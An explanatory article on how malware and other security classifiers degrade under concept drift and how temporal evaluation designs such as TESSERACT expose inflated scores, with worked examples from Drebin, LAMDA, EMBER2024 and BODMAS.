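# Security classifiers under concept drift, and how their generalization is checked before deployment

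## What does a security classifier learn, and when does it generalize?

A security classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to separate malicious files, network traffic or text from benign ones. Antivirus companies, app stores and network operators rely on such models because malicious software (malware) appears in far more variants than analysts can examine. Older detectors match files against signatures, which are fixed patterns extracted from known attacks. A classifier should also catch attacks that resemble known ones without matching them, and it should not flag harmless software (goodware). Generalization is its ability to do both on examples outside its training data.

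In security, generalization is hard to achieve and hard to check. Attackers rewrite their programs to escape detection, and ordinary developers adopt new functions and libraries, so next year's data will differ from the training data. A high score on past data doesn't show how well the classifier will perform in use. That depends largely on what the model has learned from its examples, and one early Android detector is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

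### One app through a detector

*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) presented a malware detector light enough to run on a phone, and researchers still use it as a reference point. The largest malware family (a group of malicious programs that share code or origin) in its data was FakeInstaller. Apps in this family pose as popular apps and, during installation, send text messages to premium-rate numbers that the attackers own.

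Drebin analyzes an app without running it. It reads the manifest, a file in which every Android app declares what it needs, and the program code, which a disassembler turns back into readable instructions. It collects strings from both and uses them as features. The manifest yields the hardware the app uses, the permissions it requests, the names of its components and the system events it listens for. The code yields network addresses and calls to Android's own functions (API calls), along with the permissions those calls require. For the FakeInstaller app, the strings include the permission SEND_SMS and the call sendTextMessage(). The full set of apps contained about 545,000 different strings, so each app becomes a row of that many zeros and ones. The row leaves out everything else about the app, including what it is for.

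Training also needs a label for every app, and here the labels come from other detectors. The Drebin team sent each app to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus scanners on a file, and counted the app as malware if at least two of ten chosen scanners flagged it. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) required four hits for malware and none for goodware, and left out the apps in between, about 9% of the public collection it drew on. The choice of threshold may affect results. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two Android datasets from the same years, one with a threshold of four hits and one with fifteen, and five detectors all scored higher on the second. Malware that fifteen scanners recognize is plausibly easier to detect, but the datasets also differ in their app markets and in how they date apps, so the threshold may not explain the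 whole gap. With either threshold, the model learns to predict agreement among antivirus products, which is a proxy for whether an app is malicious.

The learning method is a linear support vector machine. It treats each app as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and looks for the flat surface that separates malware from goodware with the widest margin. What comes out is one number, a weight *w*, for each feature. The score of an app *x* is the sum of the weights of the features *s* that it contains:

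f(x) = Σ w_s, over all features s in x

For FakeInstaller apps the five largest weights are, on average, 1.12 for the SMS-sending call, 0.84 for the SEND_SMS permission, 0.57 for the telephony hardware, 0.52 for sendTextMessage() and 0.50 for permission to read the phone's state. These add up to 3.55, and the app's other features raise or lower the total. If the total exceeds a threshold *t*, Drebin flags the app. A lower threshold catches more malware but raises more false alarms. With *t* set so that 1% of goodware triggered an alarm, Drebin caught 94% of the malware in a held-out random third of the apps.

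Drebin's weights reflect which strings went together with antivirus verdicts between August 2010 and October 2012, which explains its mistakes. It raised false alarms on harmless apps that send text messages and read sensitive data. It often classified apps in the Gappusin family, which mainly download other malicious apps, as benign because they have few of the usual features of malware. Removing a whole family from the training data made it hard for Drebin to detect that family, but restoring just ten examples raised average detection by more than 25 percent. Drebin generalized much better to variants of known family members than to families missing from its training data.

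Drebin's method is still in use. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) applied its feature definitions to just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, which gave 9.69 million distinct strings, and kept the 4,561 that varied enough between apps to be useful. Other security classifiers follow the same steps with different inputs. A network intrusion detector may use summaries of connections. In the botnet dataset CTU-13, which *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022) used for a tutorial, each example gives a connection's start time, duration, protocol, ports and numbers of packets and bytes. Windows malware detectors use properties of program files. A filter for malicious prompts takes text and is trained to detect input meant to make a language model misbehave. Many of these systems replace the weighted sum with a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, so no short list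 of weights shows what a score depends on.

### Counting the errors

Malware that a detector flags is a true positive (TP), and malware it misses is a false negative (FN). Goodware it flags is a false positive (FP), and goodware it passes is a true negative (TN). The table gives these counts for a detector with Drebin's error rates and 10,000 new apps, first with malware at 10%, roughly the share that Kan and colleagues estimate for Android, and then at 1%.

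| | 10% malware | 1% malware |
|---|---|---|
| Malware flagged (TP) | 940 | 94 |
| Malware missed (FN) | 60 | 6 |
| Goodware flagged (FP) | 90 | 99 |
| Goodware passed (TN) | 8,910 | 9,801 |
| Precision: TP / (TP + FP) | 91% | 49% |
| Recall: TP / (TP + FN) | 94% | 94% |
| F1 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy: (TP + TN) / all | 98.50% | 98.95% |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of malware that the detector catches. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either is low. Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when attacks are rare. In the right-hand column, accuracy has gone up even though half the alarms are false, and a detector that never flagged anything would have slightly higher accuracy, at 99%.

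AUC, the area under the ROC curve, summarizes a classifier's performance over all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen malware sample gets a higher score than a randomly chosen goodware sample, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Each axis is calculated within a single class, so the ratio of malware to goodware does not affect AUC. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives an artificial example with one positive per hundred negatives, in which the ROC curve looks excellent but precision is too low for practical use.

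AUC can also hide decay. Haque and colleagues trained a detector on 2012 apps from API Graph, an older dataset. Between the 2013 and 2014 test data, its AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.96, while the share of malware it missed rose from 22% to 48%. This happens when new malware still scores higher than most goodware but falls below the threshold that a deployed detector uses to flag malware.

The tolerable number of errors depends on who runs the detector. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues accepted a false-positive rate of 1% because the average American smartphone held 41 apps in 2012, so the rate meant less than one false alarm per phone. An app store that screens a million harmless apps at the same rate gets 10,000 false alarms. Misses and false alarms also do different kinds of harm. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of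 Malware Classification Models* that a single undetected sample can bring down machines or hold data for ransom, while frequent false alarms lead users to ignore warnings.

### The assumption behind the test result

All these figures describe a test set. They carry over to future data if the training, test and future examples are independent draws from the same probability distribution, which is called the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption. Drebin's random split makes this true of the test set, because the test apps come from the same two years and the same markets as the training apps, but it gives no information about apps from 2013.

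Write X for an app's features and Y for its label. The distribution of the two together factors into

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

where P(X) is how often each combination of features occurs, and P(Y|X) how likely an app with that combination is to be malware or goodware. The same distribution also equals P(X|Y) P(Y), where P(Y) gives the share of each class. Researchers distinguish kinds of change by the factor that moves, and Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, give a malware example for each.

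**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For instance, an Android update may make rare API calls common, while any given combination of features remains as likely to be malicious as before. The classifier can still fail because its training data had few examples of the now common combinations, so its scores for them are extrapolations.

**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Malware becomes more or less frequent but looks the same as before. The two columns of the table differ in this way. Recall stays at 94%, but the chance that a flagged app is malware falls from 91% to 49%. P(Y|X) therefore changes too, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains, but only because the base rate changed. An operator who knows the new rate can compensate by moving the threshold.

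**A change in P(Y|X) itself**, or concept shift, means the same features come to indicate a different label. Suppose every app with a certain combination of features was a harmless flashlight app during training, and then a new malware family appears with the same combination. The classifier will label the new family benign. Retraining on the same features cannot fix this, because separating the two groups requires a feature that differs between them.

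Papers disagree about which of these happens in practice. *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* (2023) classes both new malware families and API updates as covariate shift, and holds that malware drift affects only the inputs. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) attributes drift mainly to changes in malware behaviour, which it classes as a change in P(Y|X). Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of features. A new family whose feature combinations never occurred in training shifts P(X), while one whose features resemble those of the flashlight apps shifts P(Y|X). The same program can do either, depending on which features the detector extracts. Alam and colleagues also tried to measure both changes over the first year of testing on two Android datasets, and found that both grew. Their measure of the change in P(Y|X) compares how a trained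 network represents old and new apps, which is indirect evidence at best.

Security researchers usually call all kinds of shift concept drift, because they can rarely tell from finite samples how much error each kind has caused. Barbero and colleagues and Alam and colleagues both state this convention explicitly. Some recent work uses the term more narrowly. For example, *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) reserves it for a change in the relation between inputs and target.

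The distinction still matters for monitoring a classifier. An operator can compare old and new values of X as soon as the data arrive, because the comparison needs no labels. Confirming a change in P(Y|X) requires true labels, which for malware usually come with a significant delay, as *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes. An operator may therefore learn of a rise in errors long after it began, which is a reason to find out as much as possible before deployment.

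### What a check before deployment may try to establish

A check may be meant to show that the classifier performs well on later data, that it does so for reasons that will persist, or that its limits are known. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another.

Generalization to later data is the easiest kind to test. Evaluators train the classifier on examples from before a chosen date and measure its errors on examples from after it. The result covers only the changes that occurred during the test period.

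A classifier can learn a rule that is correct on its training data but fails later. Arp, Quiring and colleagues describe an intrusion detector whose training attacks come largely from one region of the network. The model may learn to recognize a range of IP addresses instead of attacks. That rule is correct within the training data, where P(Y|X) does depend on the address. It could also pass a test on later data if the attackers kept their machines for a few more months, but it would fail once they moved. The address is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label but has nothing to do with the attack itself. A rule built on a spurious feature is a shortcut.

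Error counts alone do not show whether a classifier relies on a shortcut, so researchers use explanation methods. These methods describe, in terms a person can understand, what a classifier's output depends on, either for one input or for the whole model. The explanation may be the features that mattered most, revealing examples, or a simpler model that imitates the original.

Drebin explains an app's score by listing the features with the largest weights, and even this basic explanation can help distinguish durable reasons from fragile ones. For the FakeInstaller family, the top feature is sending text messages, which is how the malware makes money. For the GoldDream family, the feature with the second-largest weight, 0.93, is the name of one server, which the attackers could replace without changing what the malware does. Drebin detected more than 90% of the samples in each family.

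Knowing a classifier's limits means knowing which inputs it can't be trusted to classify. Some limits follow from the design. Drebin reads an app's code without running it, so it can miss malicious code that the app disguises or loads later, and a user who knows this can add a second check. Other limits have to be checked for each input. Barbero and colleagues measure how much each new app differs from the training examples. If it differs too much, they reject the classifier's output and send the app to an analyst. With rejection, a detector with modest recall can be safer to deploy than one with higher recall that fails without warning, provided that analysts have time to review the rejected apps.

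## Why do classifiers trained on past attacks get worse?

A detector's weights stay fixed after training, while the files it has to judge keep changing. The factorization P(X,Y) = P(X|Y) P(Y) helps to sort the causes, because its malware part splits further. If family k makes up a share π_k of all malware, and P_k(X) is the distribution of features among its samples, then

P(X|malware) = Σ π_k P_k(X), over all families k

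A new family changes the shares because its π_k was zero in the training data and is now positive. New versions of a known family change P_k. Changes in ordinary software, or in the platform it runs on, change P(X|goodware), and a different mix of malware and goodware changes P(Y). Late or mistaken labels don't change the distribution, but they make the training data misrepresent it.

### New and changing malware

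A linear detector can recognize a new family only through features that already have weight. The same limit applies when a known family changes, as the FakeInstaller app from the previous section shows. Its five largest weights in Drebin add up to 3.55. If the threshold *t* is 2 and we ignore the app's smaller weights, Drebin flags the app.

Now suppose that the app's authors lose access to text messages. The permission to send them did become rarer in Android malware, according to Tripathi, Gomes and Botacin, in *Towards Explainable Drift Detection and Early Retrain in ML-based Malware Detection Pipelines*, because Android stopped allowing apps with this permission in its store. Without SEND_SMS (0.84) the score is 2.71, which still triggers an alarm. But the SMS-sending call (1.12) and sendTextMessage() (0.52) are useless without the permission, so the authors remove them too and charge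 their victims some other way:

f(x) = 3.55 − 0.84 − 1.12 − 0.52 = 1.07

The score has fallen below the threshold, so Drebin classifies the app as goodware. Three features that seemed to be separate evidence all depended on one way of making money, so they disappeared together. The code that replaced them raises the score only if it contains features that already had positive weights.

In this example, P_k has changed for the FakeInstaller family. Retraining helps only if the features still distinguish the family from harmless apps. If the new billing method shows up in the existing features, a retrained model can give those features a high weight. If the only remaining features are the telephony hardware and the permission to read the phone's state, and many harmless apps have both, then P(Y|X) has changed for that combination and the detector needs a new feature.

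Malware families also change for reasons unrelated to detection. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* lists bug fixes and added functions, new compilers and libraries that alter a file even when its author changed nothing, and packing or encryption that hides the code. It also cites a 2012 study that found no significant drift within families, but that study covered few families and only static features, which a program can read from a file without running it.

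Some attackers deliberately look for gaps in detection. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public services such as VirusTotal and revise the code until no scanner flags it. Unlike accidental changes, which may raise or lower a sample's detection score, these revisions only lower it, because the attacker discards every version that a scanner catches.

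Malware can also change a lot without causing errors. Tripathi and colleagues separate what a class looks like from where the decision boundary lies. If new malware differs from the old but stays equally far from the boundary, the classifier still labels it correctly. Errors can also rise when malware has not changed, if a small or skewed training set put the boundary in the wrong place.

### Goodware, class mix and labels

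Changes in goodware mainly produce false alarms. For instance, malware may be the first to use a new Android function, so the detector gives the function a positive weight. When harmless apps adopt the function, their scores rise.

When P(Y) changes, operators can adjust the threshold if they know the new class mix, but estimates of that mix vary. Kan and colleagues list estimates of the share of Android apps that are malware, from about 6% in one company's telemetry to 16.3% in the research collection AndroZoo.

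Training labels can be wrong because verdicts on malware are least reliable when it is new. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 6,315 malicious files for *EMBER2024* that none of the roughly 70 scanners on VirusTotal flagged at first. When VirusTotal rescanned the files at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products flagged each one. A team that trained a classifier on the first verdicts would have labeled these files benign.

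An operator who cannot wait for reliable labels may retrain the detector on its own predictions, which feeds its errors back into the model. In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran DroidEvolver, an Android detector that updates itself this way, on apps from 2015 and 2016. Its F1 was around 0.6 to 0.7, and the problem began in the first month of testing. When it was updated with true labels instead, its F1 stayed above 0.8.

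Spurious features can fail even if neither malware nor goodware changes. Saul and colleagues describe a collection of sandbox reports, which are logs of what a program does when analysts run it in an isolated environment. The word "Spotify" appeared in 3% of the samples, all of them malware. A learning algorithm that minimizes its training error will therefore use the word to predict malware, even though many harmless computers outside the collection run Spotify.

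### Separating the causes

Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, tried to find out which of these causes had hurt one detector. They used Android apps from 2014 to 2018, kept the five largest of 177 malware families, and trained a linear support vector machine with Drebin's features on the first six months. They split each later month's apps in half, using one half for testing and adding the other to the training data of two additional models. They called these models oracles because their training data included apps from the month being tested. One oracle was given both malware and goodware from that month, and the other only the malware.

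An oracle trained without the month's goodware performed almost the same as the full oracle, so the new goodware added little useful information. But the gap between the original model and the full oracle grew sharply in months 25, 31 and 52. The team then counted which families the full oracle caught and the original model missed. These were Airpush in month 25, and Airpush and Dnotua in months 31 and 52.

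Dnotua was a new malware family, absent from the first six months and common only from month 31. When Chow and colleagues added early Dnotua samples to the training data, detection improved greatly, though some drops remained. The oracle had learned to catch the family partly by giving more weight to two features that are not malicious. For the Dnotua apps that the original model missed, the average weight of the address googletagmanager.com rose from 0.69 to 41.65, and that of startService, a call that starts a background process, rose from 0.61 to 33.97. The address belongs to a common tracking and advertising tool and occurs in 39% of the goodware and 37% of the malware, but in 89% of Dnotua samples. So even the improved model partly relied on a feature that has little to do with the attack, and a later change in Dnotua or in goodware could undo the gain.

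To measure change within families, the team trained one classifier per family on the family's first six months and tested it on later samples. The classifiers caught 100% of later Revmob samples, 84% of Dowgin, 51% of Airpush and 37% of Kuguo. The Dnotua classifier, trained on data from the months after the family appeared, caught 99%. Revmob's two most important features, both addresses of its own servers, stayed the same in every month examined, while most of Airpush's changed.

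The classifier trained only on Dowgin also caught 94% of Kuguo, far more than Kuguo's own classifier did, but it caught just 1% of Dnotua. A family name is therefore a rough guide to how much a sample differs from the training data. A classifier may easily catch a family it wasn't trained on if that family resembles a known one, and it may miss a known family that has changed too much since training.

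These results cover one dataset, five families and a linear model. Chow and colleagues also warn that biases in data collection can look like drift. A sudden rise in Dnotua apps in a research collection may reflect which markets the researchers sampled that month as well as what attackers were doing.

Chen and colleagues instead divided drift into two effects. New samples introduce new features, such as calls to new libraries, and they also change how often old features occur and in which combinations. To compare these effects, the team used 32,000 malicious and 279,000 benign Android apps from 2015 to 2021. They retrained two versions of a neural network every month on the previous three months of data. One version always used the 20,000 best features from early 2015, while the other selected its features again each month.

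The two versions performed almost identically for seven years, although the number of distinct features in the data grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. By the end of 2021, only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 features still occurred in any app, but these were enough. Windows files from 2017 and 2018 gave the same result. The version without retraining got worse on both platforms. The decay in these detectors therefore came mostly from outdated weights on old features, and little from an outdated feature list. The experiment assumes plenty of correct labels every month, which real operators seldom have.

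### How fast performance falls

The largest long-term test on Android apps used LAMDA, the dataset of a million apps introduced earlier. Haque and colleagues trained four kinds of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for testing. They then tested the models on apps up to 2025 without retraining them. The table gives the averages for LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees.

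| Test data | F1 | Malware missed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.975 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.595 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.472 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The other three models ended with F1 scores between 0.42 and 0.48. Haque and colleagues attribute the low false-positive rate to the steadier behaviour of benign apps, which fits the drift forensics result. But the low rate is weaker evidence of that steadiness than the forensics result, because a model that detects less and less malware may be flagging fewer apps of every kind.

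The decline was uneven. F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. Berruz Chungata and colleagues distinguish abrupt, gradual and recurring drift, and LAMDA seems to contain more than one kind.

Part of the last drop comes from a change in the ratio of malicious to benign apps. LAMDA has 41,648 malicious apps from 2022, but only 794 from 2024 and 23 from 2025. It also has 44,640 benign apps from 2025, which produce about 580 false alarms at a false-positive rate of 1.3%. Even a detector that caught all 23 malicious apps would have a precision of 4% and an F1 of 0.07. The share of malware missed does not depend on this ratio, so it is the better measure here, although the average gives 2025, with its 23 malicious apps, the same weight as earlier years with tens of thousands.

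Wrong labels explain little of the decay. Haque and colleagues checked current VirusTotal verdicts and found that 5.2% of the malware from 2017 now counted as benign. That was the highest share of any year, and in most years it was below 1%. These shares are far too small to account for missing half the malware. The team also built ten versions of the dataset. Within each version, all the malware had the same number of detections, from four in the first to thirteen in the last. In every version, LightGBM's F1 fell from at least 0.69 on the held-back months to 0.25 or less in 2016–2017.

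New families played a larger part. In LAMDA's malware, 179 families first appear in 2016 and another 259 in 2019. Two thirds of the malicious apps from 2020 share a family with no other app in the dataset. Only ten families appear in every year up to 2024, and most of these, including Airpush, kept fairly stable features from year to year. This finding and the drift forensics result may both hold, despite the apparent contradiction, because a family can keep most of its features and still lose the few that a detector gives weight to.

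The amount of decay also depends on the dataset. On API Graph, the detector from the previous section missed 48% of the malware in 2014 and an average of 45% from 2015 to 2018, so it got no worse. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, also report large differences between two Android datasets over the same years. Berruz Chungata and colleagues point out that the time axis is approximate, because researchers seldom know when malware was created and use the date of modification or collection instead.

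**Drift is much weaker over short periods.** EMBER2024 contains 3.2 million files, mostly Windows programs, from September 2023 to December 2024. Joyce and colleagues trained LightGBM on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the next 12, with equal numbers of malicious and benign files. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC), which averages precision over all levels of recall, was 0.997. They concluded that their features were robust to small shifts in time.

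The first of two harder tests on the same data used 2,709 files from 75 families that were absent from the training data, together with all 303,000 benign test files. PR AUC fell to 0.899. Part of this drop occurred because malware now made up less than 1% of the files, and PR AUC, unlike the area under the ROC curve, depends on the class ratio. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much harder the new families were to detect.

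The second test used the 6,315 files that every scanner had missed at first. PR AUC was 0.57, again with few malicious files, but ROC AUC also fell from 0.997 to 0.954, so the chance that a malicious file scores below a benign one rose from about 0.3% to 4.6%. These files came from all 64 weeks, including the training period, so age cannot be the main reason. They are hard to classify because they evade detection, and classifiers and commercial scanners evidently have some of the same weaknesses.

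Performance declined clearly within a year on BODMAS, a dataset of Windows programs from 2019 and 2020. Saul and colleagues trained decision trees on static features of samples up to September 2019. F1 stayed near 0.975 for about eight months, then fell to 0.91. They also recorded separate miss rates for malware families that were in the training data and families that were not. Combining those rates with each group's share of the malware shows how much each group contributed to the extra misses.

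| | October 2019 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malware from new families | 3.4% | 15.1% |
| Missed within known families | 3.6% | 15.3% |
| Missed within new families | 50.3% | 27.0% |
| All malware missed | 5.2% | 17.1% |
| Part due to known families | 3.5 points | 13.0 points |
| Part due to new families | 1.7 points | 4.1 points |

New families were harder to detect in both months, but known families account for about 80% of the increase in misses. In July 2020, the detector missed a smaller share of new families (7%) than of known ones (11%). On BODMAS, adding each new family to the training data once would not have prevented most of the increase in misses.

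Kan and colleagues also found drift less pronounced in Windows and PDF malware than in Android malware, but the platforms are hard to compare because the datasets cover such different periods.

### Do richer inputs or language models prevent decay?

An attacker can change a program's static features by recompiling, packing or padding the file. Changing its behaviour is harder, since the program still has to steal data or survive a restart. Detectors that use behaviour should therefore get worse more slowly. Saul and colleagues tested this with sandbox reports for about 91,000 of the BODMAS programs.

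Behavioural data alone did not prevent decay. Neurlux (a neural network for behaviour reports) and two simpler models were trained on the first month of data, and all three got worse in the later months.

Performance held steady for a set of detection rules written by a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model read the report on each of 4,307 malicious programs from the first month, picked out suspicious behaviours and wrote a rule for each behaviour. The team kept a rule only if it ran properly, matched the program it came from and matched none of 7,006 benign programs. Of 13,998 rules, 8,648 passed, and an algorithm grouped these into about 2,400 clusters by similarity. A new program that matches no rule counts as benign, and one that matches more than six clusters counts as malicious. For programs in between, the language model reads the report and decides.

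The filtering matters because the language model is a poor detector by itself. In a trial with 1,000 reports it caught 96% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the benign programs. If 1% of incoming files were malicious, nine out of ten alarms would be false. With the rules, the false-positive rate averaged 0.24%.

Neurlux had a slightly higher F1 than the rules for the first six months and a lower F1 for the last six. Within known families, the rules with the language model missed between 3% and 7% of the malware each month, while the static detector's misses rose to 15%. The rules with the language model also missed fewer samples from new families than the static detector did in 11 of 12 months. The fynloski family first appeared four months after the training data ended. The static detector scored one fynloski sample 0.36 on a scale from 0 (benign) to 1 (malicious), but several rules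 matched it because older families had behaved the same way.

Saul and colleagues suggest that the language model's general knowledge keeps it from relying on shortcuts. For example, it can identify Spotify as a music service, so it won't treat the name as a sign of malware. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately from other factors. The size of the rule set may also help, since a program passes without further review only if it matches none of the clusters.

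The rules fail when the sandbox report contains little, either because the malware detected the sandbox and stayed inactive or because it crashed. Static features don't depend on the sandbox run, so Trident, the complete system, takes a majority vote among the static detector, the rules and the language model. Its F1 was 0.975 at both the start and the end of the year. On average it caught 96.4% of the malware with a false-positive rate of 0.03%, compared with 95.8% and 0.08% for a static detector that received new labels every month for 1% of the previous month's data. Trident needed no new labels, but it needs a sandbox run for every file, which can take five minutes or more.

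Gemini may have seen the BODMAS samples in training, or read about techniques that became common only after September 2019, because its training data runs to January 2025, years after those programs appeared. Saul and colleagues therefore repeated part of the experiment with malware first seen in 2026. Rules written from 4,307 samples caught 93.9% of 589 others, compared with 94.2% for the rules alone on BODMAS, so memorized samples probably do not explain the high recall. But this check did not measure decay, because the rules and the test samples came from the same 2026 collection, or false alarms on current software, because the team had no new benign programs. The evidence that the rules keep working over time still comes from a single year of data, which is older than the model that wrote them.

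## How should a classifier be tested against attacks that come later?

A test should imitate how an operator will use the classifier, training it on the examples available today and running it on files that arrive later. For years, many malware researchers instead pooled samples from the whole collection period and split the pool at random, and some reported F1 scores as high as 0.99. In the first version of *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) examined such scores for Android malware detection and concluded that flawed test designs had inflated them.

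### How random splits leak the future

The most common design is k-fold cross-validation. Researchers divide the data at random into k equal parts, train on all parts but one, test on the remaining part, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. This gives a sound estimate when the i.i.d. assumption holds. But when the data change over time, the random split lets the model train on samples newer than some of those it is tested on, which gives it information it would not have in deployment.

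Malware families make this leak large. Suppose a family has three samples and a researcher uses ten-fold cross-validation. When one sample is in the test fold, each of the other two has about a 90% chance of being in the training data, so the chance that at least one of them is there is about 99%. In real use, the training data contains no samples from a family that appears later. Drebin needed only ten examples to get much better at detecting a family it had missed, so a few leaked samples can raise a score considerably.

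A random split also leaks information through goodware, because the training data shows which libraries, servers and Android functions will be common years later, and in which class.

*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of datasets for protecting industrial control systems, describes the same problem outside malware, in sensor readings and network traffic. Readings taken moments apart are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies in both the training and the test data. The review cites experiments in which F1 and AUC were much higher with random splits than with splits by date.

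Splitting by date does not stop every leak. Arp and colleagues use the term data snooping for any training that relies on information an operator would not have, and distinguish three forms. Temporal snooping ignores the order of the data, as a random split does. Test snooping uses the test set before the final evaluation, for instance to choose features. Selective snooping cleans the data with knowledge from the whole dataset, for instance by removing outliers before the split. Test and selective snooping can occur even if every training example is older than every test example. A common mistake is to calculate how rare each word or string is across all the data before setting the test data aside. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* lists two other leaks, time windows that span the split and alarm thresholds set on test data. Researchers should therefore separate the test data before they do anything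 else with the dataset.

### TESSERACT's three constraints

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues grouped errors in test design into temporal bias and spatial bias. Temporal bias is a misleading, usually inflated result caused by training and test data whose dates could not occur together in real use. Spatial bias is a misleading result caused by an unrealistic ratio of malware to goodware. They proposed three constraints to prevent both, which Kan and colleagues kept in the 2024 extended version.

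Let Tr be the training set and Ts the test set, with the test period divided into equal slots of length Δ, such as a month.

**C1: training precedes testing.**

time(s_i) < time(s_j), for every s_i in Tr and every s_j in Ts

Every training example must be older than every test example. Earlier researchers had already proposed this rule.

**C2: malware and goodware share time windows.**

t_k ≤ time(s) < t_k + Δ, for all malware and goodware s in test slot k

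If the goodware in a dataset is newer than the malware, a model can separate the two by which version of Android's functions they call, and so learn to tell old apps from new ones instead of detecting malware. Kan and colleagues therefore recommend that the goodware and malware in training data come from the same period.

**C3: the test ratio matches the real one.**

δ ≈ σ̂

Here δ is the average share of malware in the test data and σ̂ is the estimated share in real use. For Android, Kan and colleagues set both to 10% and let individual months vary between 8% and 12%. C3 applies only to test data, so developers may train on any ratio that gives good results.

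C1 and C2 depend on accurate dates. Kan and colleagues dated each app by the last change to the file that holds its code. For all 25,000 apps they checked, this date matched the date the app first appeared on VirusTotal. But Chow and colleagues consider it unreliable, because attackers can easily alter it and Android's developer tools have removed it by default since 2016.

Even a correct creation date may be the wrong date for ordering a test. Security companies confirmed to Chow and colleagues that old malware keeps circulating. A test ordered by creation date puts this old malware in the training period and only newly created apps in the test period, so it may be harder than real use. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date an app entered the store, which is closer to what the store's own scanner would face. The date an app was first submitted to VirusTotal is a poor substitute. For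 Google Play malware from 2023, it matched the store's upload date no better than a random date did.

Results can also differ greatly between datasets that satisfy all three constraints, as Chow and colleagues' scores on the two Android datasets did.

### What happened to the scores

Kan and colleagues applied the constraints to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, of which 26,387 were malware. They tested Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. For the realistic test, they trained both models on 2014 apps and tested them on apps from 2015 to 2018 without retraining. They also limited the models to 10,000 features, which they chose using only 2014 data to avoid leaking information from the test years.

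The 2019 study used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Its second detector was MaMaDroid, which represents an app by the patterns of calls between its functions. The table gives F1 for both studies, with 10% malware in both the training and test data.

| Test design | Drebin, 2019 study | MaMaDroid, 2019 study | Drebin, 2024 study | DeepDrebin, 2024 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
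| Some test apps older than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Malware and goodware from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Realistic | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

In the 2024 study, Drebin's F1 fell from 0.85 in cross-validation to 0.47 in the realistic test, and DeepDrebin's fell from 0.84 to 0.36. The models, features and class ratio were the same in both tests, so the drop comes from the dates of the samples.

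Taking malware and benign apps from different periods raised both scores in the 2019 study. In the 2024 study, it lowered Drebin's score and left DeepDrebin's almost unchanged. A likely reason is that a model that learns to separate old apps from new ones scores higher when the test data have the same gap in dates between malware and benign apps as the training data, and lower when they don't. Violating C2 therefore makes a score unreliable, but not always too high.

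The apparent gap between Drebin and DeepDrebin in the realistic test deserves little weight. Elsewhere in the same study, Kan and colleagues report 3,201 false alarms and 13,251 misses for Drebin over the four test years, and 4,711 and 13,180 for DeepDrebin. With about 20,000 malicious apps in the test data, both classifiers would have an F1 of roughly 0.45.

These figures come from two detectors that went four years without updates and were tested on apps that are now at least eight years old. They show how much test design can change a score, but they are weak evidence of how well a current product works.

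### How the class ratio changes a score

A detector might catch 80% of malware and raise a false alarm on 2% of goodware. The table shows its results on 10,000 apps at different ratios of malware to goodware.

| | 10% malware | 50% malware | 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware flagged (TP) | 800 | 4,000 | 7,200 |
| Malware missed (FN) | 200 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Goodware flagged (FP) | 180 | 100 | 20 |
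| Precision | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.997 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

As in the earlier example with rarer malware, only the ratio differs between the columns.

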